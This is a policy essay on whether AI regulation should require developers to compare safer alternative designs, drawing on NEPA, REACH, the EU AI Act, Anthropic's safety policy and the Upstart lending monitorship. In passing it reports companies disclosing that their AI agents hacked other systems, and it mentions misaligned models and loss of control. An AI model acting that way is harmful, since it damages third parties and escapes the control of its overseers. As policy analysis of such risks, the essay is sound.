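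The bill has made little progress. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" on August 3, 2026. PRIA's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, records two more cosponsors in March 2026 and no roll-call votes. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

By the autumn, attention had shifted to AI agents that hack other systems, after companies disclosed that their own models had done so. At a hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley promoted a separate bill to make companies liable for "reckless" design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that he and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, introduced legislation on civil and criminal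 liability for such hacking. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan drafted a CLAIM Act in the House that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

These proposals could treat alternatives differently. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a memo showing that managers rejected a safer design recommended by their engineers would be strong evidence of it. A developer that had never looked for a safer design might be harder to prove reckless. At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes whether or not it was careless. Pure strict liability would make the alternatives test unnecessary, because the developer would pay even if no safer design existed, though it would still have a financial reason to look for one.

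### Whether disclosure changes the choice

Under a disclosure duty, a developer could still decide what to release, write a comparison that favours that choice and carry on. An impact statement doesn't prevent this, and people still dispute how far NEPA has changed what agencies build. The OMB rules also leave a lot of room for it, because an agency's own staff write the assessment and another employee reviews it. The 2025 version exempts small, short pilot programmes, and both versions let the agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations.

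Supporters can reply that developers sometimes change a decision while preparing the comparison, before they publish it. Engineers who have to explain why an agent needs internet access may discover that it doesn't. Preparing the comparison is most likely to help when the safer option is cheap and nobody had considered it. It won't help much if the developer has already rejected the safer option because customers would pay less for it.

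Publication also lets other people act on the developer's statement. An outside researcher can propose a design that the developer missed, and a customer can refuse to buy a system if the statement shows that the developer rejected a safer version. If the law allows someone to sue, a court can reject an inadequate statement, as courts do under NEPA. The federal AI rules don't provide evidence of whether publication has these effects, because agencies don't have to publish their full assessments.

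Disclosure would also make it easier to hold developers liable. A published comparison might give an injured person a reasonable alternative design at the start of a lawsuit, which they would otherwise have to obtain through the courts. But developers would know this when they wrote the comparison. Their lawyers might remove any promising design that the company had decided not to use, which would also leave regulators with less information. A law could discourage this by penalising developers that leave out designs they had tested, although someone would still have to discover the omission.

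Publication also has drawbacks in AI. Reisman and colleagues list trade secrecy as a challenge for public notice. A detailed account of how a model behaves without a certain safeguard might also help people who want to remove it. A developer could give the sensitive parts to a regulator and publish the rest, but customers and outside researchers would then have less information.

### Harm that nobody can undo

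The main weakness of liability is that it applies only after harm is done. Compensation can pay for deleted records or a damaged business, but it cannot reverse a pandemic that someone caused with an AI system's help.

The usual answer is that the prospect of a lawsuit affects decisions long before an accident. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, says that the AI LEAD Act would give companies an incentive to design their systems safely instead of rushing them to market. This is plausible for harms that a company can afford to pay for. The incentive is too weak for much larger harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

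Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $200 million safeguard would remove that risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that in lawsuits, so its expected loss is at most $50 million. It would save money by leaving the safeguard out, even if the liability system worked perfectly.

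Supporters of liability have two ways to narrow this gap. First, smaller incidents may come before a disaster, and the hacking that prompted the Senate hearing could be an example. If companies have to pay for those incidents, they may adopt tighter permissions that also make a catastrophe less likely. Second, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become disasters, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still has money. Both ideas depend on a smaller accident happening first, so they would do little about a model whose first serious failure was the disaster itself.

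Courts can issue orders as well as award money. The AI LEAD Act would let the Attorney General, state attorneys general and injured individuals ask for an injunction, which could force a developer to change a design or withdraw it. Under the current draft, though, a developer violates the design provisions only once its system has harmed a claimant, so a court probably could not intervene until after a first accident. Congress could fix this by allowing injunctions against threatened harm, much as the HUD rule covers discrimination that has not happened yet. Without an accident as evidence, however, the challenger would find it harder to prove that a safer design existed.

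Disclosure happens early enough to prevent harm, but it leaves the decision to the developer. Even if liability were added, a company could publish an honest comparison, choose the more dangerous design and risk being sued for more than it could pay. To prevent harm that large, a government needs the power to stop a release, and it could use that power to enforce a limit on risk without comparing designs.

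## The case for judging the risk itself, without comparing designs

People who live with a dangerous system care how likely it is to hurt them, and it is little comfort that the developer had no safer way to build it. Opponents of the alternatives test can therefore argue that a regulator should set a limit on risk, or weigh the risk against the benefits, and leave the choice of design to the developer.

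### How a comparison can go wrong

An alternatives test can let a very dangerous design through or block a nearly harmless one. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in which a serious accident would cost $10 billion, each system brings $50 million of benefits a year, and the regulator allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident per year.

| Proposed system | Yearly chance of a serious accident | Safest other design that meets the need | Fixed limit | Cost-benefit analysis | Strict alternatives test |
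|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology assistant | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Translation tool | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 11 million, for an extra $1 million a year | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Bug-fixing agent with internet access | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million without internet access, at no extra cost | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |

The virology assistant passes the alternatives test, even though its risk is 100 times the limit, because the only other design is twice as dangerous. The translation tool has a hundredth of the risk the limit allows, but it fails the test because another version is about 9% safer. Switching to that version would cost $1 million and prevent about $90 of expected damage a year.

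Supporters of the test can repair both errors. A ceiling on risk would stop the virology assistant, and a rule that counted not deploying as an alternative might also stop it. For the translation tool, the law could ignore alternatives that are only slightly safer. That would be sensible anyway, because a 9% difference could easily be a measurement error, and an unfamiliar substitute sometimes turns out worse than the original.

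The bug-fixing agent's risk is already half the fixed limit, so the developer has no legal reason to remove the internet connection, although doing so would cut the risk by 90% for free. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that AI comes with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models. Amodei isn't proposing an alternatives test there, but if he is right, a regulator that checks only whether a system is under the limit will miss many cheap improvements.

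Cost-benefit analysis works well for the translation tool and the agent, provided that the analyst compares both versions of each. For the virology assistant, the result depends entirely on the dollar value assigned to an accident. At $10 billion, the expected damage is $10 million a year, well below the $50 million in benefits. At $100 billion, the expected damage is $100 million a year, and the system fails the test. There is no agreed dollar value for a pandemic, and the people who would suffer from one may get none of the benefits.

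A fixed limit on risk avoids putting a monetary value on an accident, but it requires a believable estimate of the accident's probability. If the developer of the virology assistant wrongly put the risk at 1 in a million, the system would pass. An alternatives test can sometimes work without that estimate, because it only requires knowing how the designs' risks compare.

### A duty with no stopping point

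There is always one more design to examine or safeguard to add, so developers might never know when they have done enough. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) makes a similar argument against the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The draft's main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs, education and essential services. It required providers (the Act's term for developers) to reduce the risks from these systems "as far as possible" through design and development.

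The phrase came from European law on medical devices, where it had already caused trouble. The device regulation limits it to reductions that do not worsen the balance between benefit and risk, but the Commission left that limit out of the AI draft. In 2010 the Commission had objected to an international standard that let device makers consider costs. The standards body then clarified that device makers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The industry group for the organisations that certify devices reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to put their cost analysis in a separate document.

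Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a maker had done everything possible. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, "state of the art" seems to have meant little more than good current industry practice. They expected the same to happen with AI, which would leave large technology companies to set the level of safety. They noted that Google had just announced it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI.

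They preferred a standard of reasonableness, as in negligence law, where a court weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. Lower speed limits prevent accidents, for example, but a limit of five kilometres an hour would make driving much less useful. A reasonableness standard can also be stricter than a requirement to do everything possible to reduce risk, because a provider might do all that and still leave more risk than the benefits justify.

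Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that reasonableness calls for value judgments, and that companies have an interest in settling doubtful cases in favour of lower costs. They suggest ALARP, the British standard that excuses companies only from grossly disproportionate precautions. They also want regulators to issue guidance and affected groups to have a say.

These arguments count against making developers rule out every safer design, but much less against the reasonable search that Black and colleagues propose. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain reasonableness using a statement of European tort principles that lists "the availability and the costs of precautionary or alternative methods" as a factor. So a court that applied their preferred standard would still consider whether a safer design was available.

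### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The final wording is a compromise. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the online version of the law as of July 2026, requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" and that providers eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". The European Parliament proposed "technically feasible" in place of "possible". It also wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final text omits "reasonably". The Council, which represents the member states, contributed the rule that Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

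Providers must first address a risk through the system's design. They must then add controls for any risk they cannot eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. Before selling the system, they must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance.

The design rule works somewhat like an alternatives test. It takes the system's intended purpose as given, as an alternatives test does with the need, and a feasible safer version counts against the provider. Suppose a hiring tool uses an input that disadvantages women and would work just as well without it. A provider that kept the input would probably break the rule. But the provider only has to improve its own system. It doesn't have to consider a competitor's approach, structured interviews by people, or not selling the tool at all, and it doesn't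 have to show that nothing safer would meet the same need. The separate requirement of acceptable risk is closer to a fixed limit, although the Act gives no figure for it.

It is unclear whether Article 9 of the AI Act lets providers take costs into account. NEPA and REACH both refer to economic as well as technical feasibility, while Article 9 mentions only technical feasibility, so read literally it could demand more than either. Lawyers disagree about whether words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" allow providers to weigh costs and benefits. Ebers (2025), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis and argues that it over-regulates some areas and under-regulates others. The question may not be settled soon, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

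### What counts as acceptable risk for frontier models

The most advanced general-purpose models come under other parts of the Act. Their developers can comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

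For each of these risks, the developer defines measurable tiers, mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer explains which tiers are acceptable and why, adds a safety margin, and may release the model only if the risk is acceptable with that margin included. If it isn't, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

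Each developer decides for itself how much risk to accept. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must do so in advance, so they cannot relax the criteria just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this approach as an advance on normal practice, in which companies compare test results with capability thresholds and do not estimate the actual risk. The estimate can still be a word such as "moderate", and there is no regulator's ceiling here like the 1 in 100,000 in the invented table.

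No measure in the Code makes a developer compare several designs and pick the least risky. A developer that had found an equally useful but safer version could release the riskier one, as long as it judged the risk acceptable. The main check on this is a general expectation that developers will often need "state of the art" safeguards, the standard that worked poorly for medical devices. The Code does call for other comparisons. Developers must report how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. They also get lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences, and have no other known feature that would materially increase the risk.

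Companies also write their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had one by November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared them with the Code's rule on releases. Anthropic has since changed the most basic part of its test. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the early versions of the policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

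Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company instead publishes regular reports on whether the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. This is closer to cost-benefit analysis than to a fixed limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, goes through the ways its models could cause a catastrophe and argues, for instance, that the expected harm from known misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) is low. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic should also admit in these reports when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to the danger from competitors' models. Because that test compares a model with what other companies have released, a developer in a reckless industry could pass it easily even if it had a much safer design of its own available.

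### Delay, company size and less careful rivals

Anthropic gave up the absolute limit because of its competitors. It argued that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

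Opponents of an alternatives test can say the same about time spent comparing designs. Under the European Commission's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. A developer that evaluated five designs one after another would need 100 business days, or nearly five months. Evaluating them all at once would take more staff and computing power, which a large company can afford more easily. Court challenges could add delay, as they have for some projects under NEPA.

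Recent complaints about the burden of AI rules mostly concern rules that already exist. Project DISCO, a technology-industry policy blog, wants the European Commission to consider the economic and social advantages of AI systems as well as their risks, and blames overlapping digital laws for holding back AI in Europe. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the experts warn that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. A duty to compare designs would be much harder to defend if it applied to all of them.

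Supporters can answer much of this by limiting the duty. Designs that share a trained model do not each need a full evaluation, because most of the results carry over when the developer changes only the permissions or adds a monitor. The Code's shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models already relies on lighter tests. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies from the more expensive comparisons. Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and the Code lets those developers submit less detailed reports.

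The argument about rivals is harder to answer, but it applies to any rule strict enough to stop a release. Anthropic used it against an absolute limit on risk, the rule many opponents of comparison would prefer. A law that covered every company selling in a market would remove much of the advantage of being careless there, though it would not reach foreign developers that stayed out of that market. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to oversee all the relevant developers, under internationally coordinated standards.

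A leading company will sometimes accept a delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It is too early to tell whether less careful competitors will benefit.

### Combining a limit with a comparison

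A law can combine these approaches, as Article 60(4) of REACH already does with two of them. That article could still block something like the translation tool, because it has no exemption for very small risks.

British safety regulation offers a better model. The Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety, generally treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, risks must be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (the ALARP standard).

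An AI regulator could do something similar with a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 and a floor of 1 in a million. In the invented example, it would refuse the virology assistant, even though no safer design exists. It would approve the translation tool without comparing designs. The bug-fixing agent falls between the two levels, so its developer would have to compare designs and would end up removing the internet connection. All three results are arguably right, and developers would spend time on comparisons only where the risk was large enough to matter.

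Nobody can yet place a frontier model on such a scale with much confidence. Capability tiers like those in the Code could stand in for the probabilities. A model no more capable than one already on the market, with equally good safeguards, would need no comparison. A more capable model would need one, and a model in the highest tier could not go on sale. Tiers are a crude substitute because they measure what a model can do, which is weak evidence of how likely it is to do it.

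*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight, then making the rules more specific as regulators gain experience. It assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. On that view, the developer should prepare the comparison of designs and the regulator should review it.

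The ceiling is different, because Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and a company has an obvious reason to choose a ceiling that its next model will stay under. If developers kept setting their own ceilings, as they do under the Code, few models would exceed them, and limiting risk would depend mostly on the comparison of designs.

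## How the need is defined

A developer can pass an alternatives test before anyone compares designs by wording the need so that only its own design can meet it. In cases about airports, reservoirs and other projects, American courts have disagreed for decades about how far an agency should accept an applicant's account of what it needs.

### An airport in Ohio and a reservoir in Illinois

In the late 1980s Burlington Air Express, a cargo airline operating from an old hangar in Fort Wayne, Indiana, looked at 17 sites in four states and chose Toledo Express Airport in Ohio. The local port authority expected the move to create 1,000 jobs and asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve an expansion of the airport. In its environmental impact statement, the FAA examined only two options in depth: approving the expansion and doing nothing. People who lived near the airport or camped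 in a neighbouring park sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the FAA's limited range of options in *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991).

Citizens Against Burlington had argued that the FAA should have studied leaving Burlington in Fort Wayne. Clarence Thomas, who joined the Supreme Court later that year, wrote the majority opinion. *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington* (Kirsch and Rippy, 1991) quotes its central claim: "The goals of an action delimit the universe of the action's reasonable alternatives." Thomas took the FAA's goal to be helping Toledo's economy by launching a cargo hub there. Neither staying in Fort Wayne nor building a hub in another city could achieve that. He agreed that an agency may not define its objectives so narrowly that only one option would achieve them. But he thought the FAA should take account of what the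 applicant wanted, and that Congress had not asked it to decide where the country's airports should go.

Judge James Buckley dissented, arguing that the FAA should have treated Burlington's "Toledo-or-bust" position with some scepticism instead of simply accepting it. Under the majority's approach, a company could limit the study to two options, its own plan and no action, by announcing that nothing else was acceptable.

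Kirsch and Rippy blame the result on a failure to separate "purpose" from "need". They define a need as a lack of something, which an agency should describe objectively and use to decide which alternatives to study. A purpose is what someone hopes to achieve with a particular option. Suppose a region is short of electricity and a company wants to build a nuclear reactor. The need is more electricity, so the agency should study other ways of supplying it. If the agency instead wrote that the "purpose and need" was to supply electricity, encourage the nuclear industry and create jobs, it would exclude most of those alternatives.

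Six years later, another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, rejected Thomas's approach in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam Sugar Creek and create a lake to supply itself and a rural water district with 15,000 customers. It needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, whose impact statement considered only ways of supplying both from a single source. The court called this a "defining-away of alternatives", because the general goal was to get water to two places, which did not have to share a source. For example, Marion might have connected its treatment plant to an existing pipeline from Rend Lake, seven miles away, while the new lake would have been 12 miles away.

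The Seventh Circuit accepted that a single source was possibly, "even probably", the best solution, but objected that the Corps had never checked. Marion argued that two projects would cost more than one, but the court found no cost figures or concrete proposals to support this. The court added that a contract between Marion and the water district could not rule out other options, because private agreements cannot limit the public's interest in the environment.

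*Water Wars in Wet Williamson* (Sack, 2006) reported that the Corps later reversed itself and found that Marion's reservoir did not comply with Clean Water Act guidelines, because both Marion and the water district could get water from Rend Lake. Rend Lake would also have been a single source, so it met even the narrow definition of the need. The Corps had originally dismissed it because it wrongly believed the water was unavailable. A mistake about feasibility can therefore rule out a good alternative even when the definition of the need does not.

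A regulator who followed the *Busey* ruling might accept "repair bugs overnight with no engineer awake" as the need for the bug-fixing agent. One who followed *Simmons* would ask why no engineer can be awake, and might restate the need as having working software by morning.

Thomas objected to the second approach, arguing that nobody knows how to tell general goals from specific ones, or who should do it. This is a fair criticism. Working software is itself a way of keeping customers happy, and they might be happier if the company wrote fewer bugs in the first place, so a regulator has to stop broadening the goal at some point. *Simmons* suggests a workable rule: an applicant can include a restriction in the need if it can support that restriction with evidence. American judges may now be less willing to enforce such a rule, because the Supreme Court told them in 2025 to defer heavily to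 agencies in NEPA cases. A legislature writing a new law for AI could still adopt it.

### How well an alternative has to work

People can agree on the need and still disagree about how well an alternative must meet it. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court said an alternative employment practice had to be "equally effective" in achieving the employer's goals. Congress set that decision aside when it wrote the alternatives step into Title VII, but courts still use the phrase in some other discrimination cases.

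*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, describes the dispute over this wording. When HUD wrote its housing rule in 2013, it refused to require that an alternative practice be equally effective. The rule requires only that the alternative "could" serve the defendant's interests. A federal court in New York later confirmed that claimants under the rule need not show equal effectiveness.

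The two standards may be closer in practice than they sound. One court took "equally effective" to mean comparable rather than identical, and federal bank examiners have used "approximately equally effective". Relman Colfax points out that courts sometimes use both kinds of wording in the same case.

It matters whether the law requires an alternative to perform as well as the company's design or only to serve the company's interest, because a company usually picks the design that scores best on the measure it cares about. Nearly every alternative will score at least slightly worse, so a rule of strict equality lets the company reject one for a trivial shortfall. If the alternative only has to serve the company's interest, someone must decide how large a shortfall is too large. No court would say, for example, that choosing borrowers by lottery met a lender's need, even though the lender would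 still be making loans.

Cost raises the same problem. The Supreme Court treated cost as relevant to whether an alternative was equally effective. In 1991 a federal appeals court said that an alternative must at least be economically feasible, but it declined to decide whether a feasible but more expensive one could count as "equally effective".

That question would come up often in AI, because many safeguards use staff time or computing power. If any extra cost disqualified a safer design, the test would require only free improvements, such as cutting off internet access that an agent does not use. If cost mattered only when a developer could not afford it, a large laboratory might have to spend huge sums on a tiny reduction in risk. A rule that compared the cost of each safeguard with the risk it removes, as the British ALARP standard does, would avoid both results.

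### Upstart and the meaning of "as accurate"

The most detailed public dispute over these standards concerned Upstart, a company whose machine-learning model helps banks and investors decide whom to lend to and at what price. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, worried that the model's use of information about applicants' education would harm communities of color. In December 2020 they and Upstart agreed that Relman Colfax would act as an independent monitor, with help from statisticians.

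The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. Under the monitor's method, this gap triggered a search for less discriminatory models, though it did not prove that Upstart had broken the law. The monitor assumed that Upstart had a legitimate need to predict accurately whether borrowers would default and whether they would repay early, which reduces the interest that lenders earn. It did not test this assumption, and noted that the law on what counts as a legitimate need in lending is unsettled.

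Upstart measured accuracy with a confidential "error metric", on which a lower score is better. To calculate the score, it divided its past loans into equal parts, trained the model on all but one, and tested it on the one left out. It repeated this for each part and averaged the results.

The average depends partly on which loans end up in which part. Using five parts, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the exercise on similar loans, the average would fall within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time. The monitor called such a range the "uncertainty interval". It proposed counting an alternative as meeting Upstart's need if the alternative's average error was within the baseline model's 68% interval. It reasoned that Upstart must consider any score in that range good enough, because Upstart had chosen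 to use a model that might score anywhere within it.

After ruling out most of the models it had trained, the monitor concentrated on two.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error compared with the baseline | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Within the 10-point interval | Yes | No |
| Approval rates | Smaller gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants | Every group at 90% or more of the comparison group's rate |
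| Applicants accepting loans | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | Down about 3.6% | Down about 12.2% |

Whether these models met "the need" depended on whose need it was and how it was defined. Upstart collects a fee for each accepted loan, so both models would have increased its direct income. But its partners would have earned less and might eventually have taken their money elsewhere. If Upstart had needed only to predict defaults, Model 2 would have done as well as the baseline. It looked worse only when the measure also included early repayment.

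The profit figures are rough because they assume the baseline model's predictions were exactly right, but the monitor knew that the model predicted too many defaults. Nobody could tell how many rejected applicants would have repaid, and a model that approved more of them might have recovered some of the lost profit.

The monitor also tested whether small differences in the error metric last. It trained a simple baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it beat the baseline on two of the five parts. The evidence is weak because it covers a single quarter and neither model was Upstart's full system. The monitor had also used data up to early 2021 when deciding which variables to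 remove, so some information about the later loans had leaked into the alternative. Still, the result suggests that a company should not assume a small lead on past data will continue after release.

Upstart rejected the uncertainty interval and wanted to test both models on the same loans and measure the difference. Suppose, for example, that the baseline scores 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five sets of loans, and the alternative scores 5 points higher, which is worse, on each. The baseline averages 500 with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 505 falls well within the interval. But the alternative did worse on all five sets, so the difference is probably real. The baseline's scores vary because some sets of loans are harder to predict than others, and this affects both models equally.

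Upstart was right about the statistics, but a real difference can still be too small to matter to a business. The monitor was trying to find out whether the difference mattered. The uncertainty interval is an awkward way to do so because it shrinks as a company tests more, and more testing should not change how much accuracy a lender needs. With the 15 parts that Upstart normally used, the monitor put the standard error at about 5 points, so Model 2 only just qualified. The monitor thought this estimate was probably too low because the repeated tests were not independent.

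It would be better to decide in advance how much accuracy a company can give up. Some lenders already do this, and might accept an alternative if a standard measure of accuracy falls by no more than 5%, for instance because they would tolerate the same decline in a model already in use. Similarly, Upstart typically updated its model only if the change improved the error metric by at least 1 point. That rule would make it hard for Upstart to reject an alternative that was half a point worse, but Model 2 was nearly 5 points worse.

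Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2 and instead asked Upstart to apply the same method to future versions. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart rejected the interval, arguing that its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible, and the parties never agreed on another standard. Upstart accepted almost everything else. It improved its testing before each update and agreed to search for alternatives when a group's approval rate fell below 90% of the comparison group's.

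The monitor admitted that a court might side with Upstart. But it warned that if an alternative has to match the baseline exactly, a company will "rarely if ever" adopt one, and that the company's testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its own method could substantially reduce disparities, a claim the monitor did not verify.

A safer AI agent might complete 97% of its tasks when the baseline completes 98%. If the regulator has not decided beforehand whether a one-point difference matters, the developer could use that difference to reject the safer design.

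### One application for many uses

A broad description of the need can exclude alternatives as effectively as a narrow one. Suppose a manufacturer applies under REACH to use a hazardous coating on both aircraft parts and building fittings. A safer coating might work on the fittings but fail on the aircraft parts. If the application treats the two as one use, the manufacturer can truthfully say that no substitute meets all its requirements, and keep using the hazardous coating for both.

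The EU faced this problem with chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating. In 2020 the European Commission authorised several uses of it in a single decision. One covered surface treatment in the aerospace industry, and another covered architecture, cars, metal manufacturing and general engineering. The European Parliament challenged the decision, and in April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the authorisation for most of the uses at issue (Case C-144/21). According to a Danish summary, *MRF 2023.94* (2023), it did so because the risk assessment was inadequate and the information about alternatives was deficient. The court had already ruled on the evidence for a lack of alternatives in a case about lead chromate pigments, *Case C‑389/19 P* (2021).

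The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) explains that applicants must now describe each use precisely enough for a meaningful analysis of alternatives. Phrases such as "various items" or "for demanding sectors" are too vague. Applicants can group products that need the same function and level of performance instead of analysing each one separately. They must also justify the function the substance provides and the level of performance they require. A company that says it needs a very hard coating, for example, has to explain why a slightly softer one would not do.

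Companies often say that their customers would refuse a substitute, but the European Commission wants strong evidence of this. The applicant must show that it cannot accept any loss of performance, even after trying to explain to its customers why it needs to switch. An AI developer might claim that nobody would buy an agent that asks for approval before each repair. Under a similar rule, it would have to show that it had offered customers that version and explained the risk.

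When the Commission checked its other pending applications, it found 12 that did not comply, mostly because the applicants had not justified the function or level of performance. After the ruling, companies covered by the annulled parts of the decision could keep using chromium trioxide until the Commission made a new decision.

### Whether the need deserves protection

All of these tests accept that the applicant's aim is worth pursuing. A company that wants a shinier tap can argue about which coatings are shiny enough, but it does not have to show that anyone needs a shiny tap. The EU has proposed a way to ask that question in the European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept* (2024). Under it, a use of one of the most harmful substances counts as essential only if it meets two criteria:

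1. Health or safety depends on the use, or society could not function properly without it.
2. There are no acceptable alternatives.

The concept of essential use comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out most uses of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1992 its members agreed to exempt essential uses, which came to include asthma inhalers.

The European Commission would judge each use of a substance rather than the whole product. A substance might be necessary in a surgical lamp but not a household one, or in an aircraft's engine but not its carpet. Functions that provide only convenience, leisure, decoration or luxury would not normally count as necessary. Regulators could start with whichever criterion was easier to decide, so they would not need to look for a substitute for a carcinogen in a decorative finish.

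The second criterion also sets a different standard of performance. An acceptable alternative must be safer and work well enough that "society can accept" it as delivering the service. The applicant's preference for something slightly better would not be decisive. If this standard had applied in the Upstart dispute, the monitor would have asked how accurate the public needs lending models to be, and Upstart's wish for the most accurate model would have carried less weight.

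The essential-use concept has no legal force until the EU puts it into a specific law, and no EU law defined essential uses when the Commission published its criteria. The concept would fit most AI badly. People use AI largely to save time or for entertainment, and a rule against all such uses would prevent a great deal of harmless activity. The Commission intends the concept only for the most harmful substances. The closest equivalent in AI would be a short list of especially dangerous features, such as detailed help with pathogens. A laboratory developing vaccines might need that feature, but a student doing biology homework would not.

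### A hospital with three options

A hospital wants to spend less time on discharge summaries, which explain a patient's treatment and medicines to the family doctor. It has three options:

- A template with blanks for a doctor to fill in, which takes 15 minutes per patient.
- A drafting model that can read patient records but not change them. A doctor corrects and files each draft, which takes five minutes.
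- An agent that writes the summary and updates the patient's list of medicines by itself. Doctors check some of its work, which takes an average of one minute per patient.

Suppose the agent is the riskiest design, because it could enter a wrong dose that nobody notices, and the template is the safest. A real hospital would have to check this ranking, since a tired doctor can also write the wrong dose in a template. Whether a less risky design would meet the need then depends on how the hospital states that need.

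| Stated need | Options that meet it | Safest of these |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary for every patient | All three | Template |
| An accurate summary in no more than five minutes of a doctor's time | Drafting model and agent | Drafting model |
| Records that update without waiting for a doctor | Agent | Agent |

The last version resembles "Toledo or bust" because it describes the agent more than any problem the hospital has. A regulator could ask why the records can't wait for a doctor. If the hospital replies that its doctors are overworked, its real need is to save their time, and the drafting model would already save ten minutes per patient.

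The hospital might object that the agent saves more time. If it discharges 60 patients a day, the drafting model takes four more hours of doctors' time each day than the agent does. At $150 an hour, that is about $219,000 a year. If an alternative has to be equally effective, the hospital could reject the drafting model for this reason. If the alternative only has to serve the hospital's interest, the hospital would probably have to show that it could not spare the four hours. A broader need, such as giving doctors more time with patients, would add other options, including hiring clerks to fill in most of the template.

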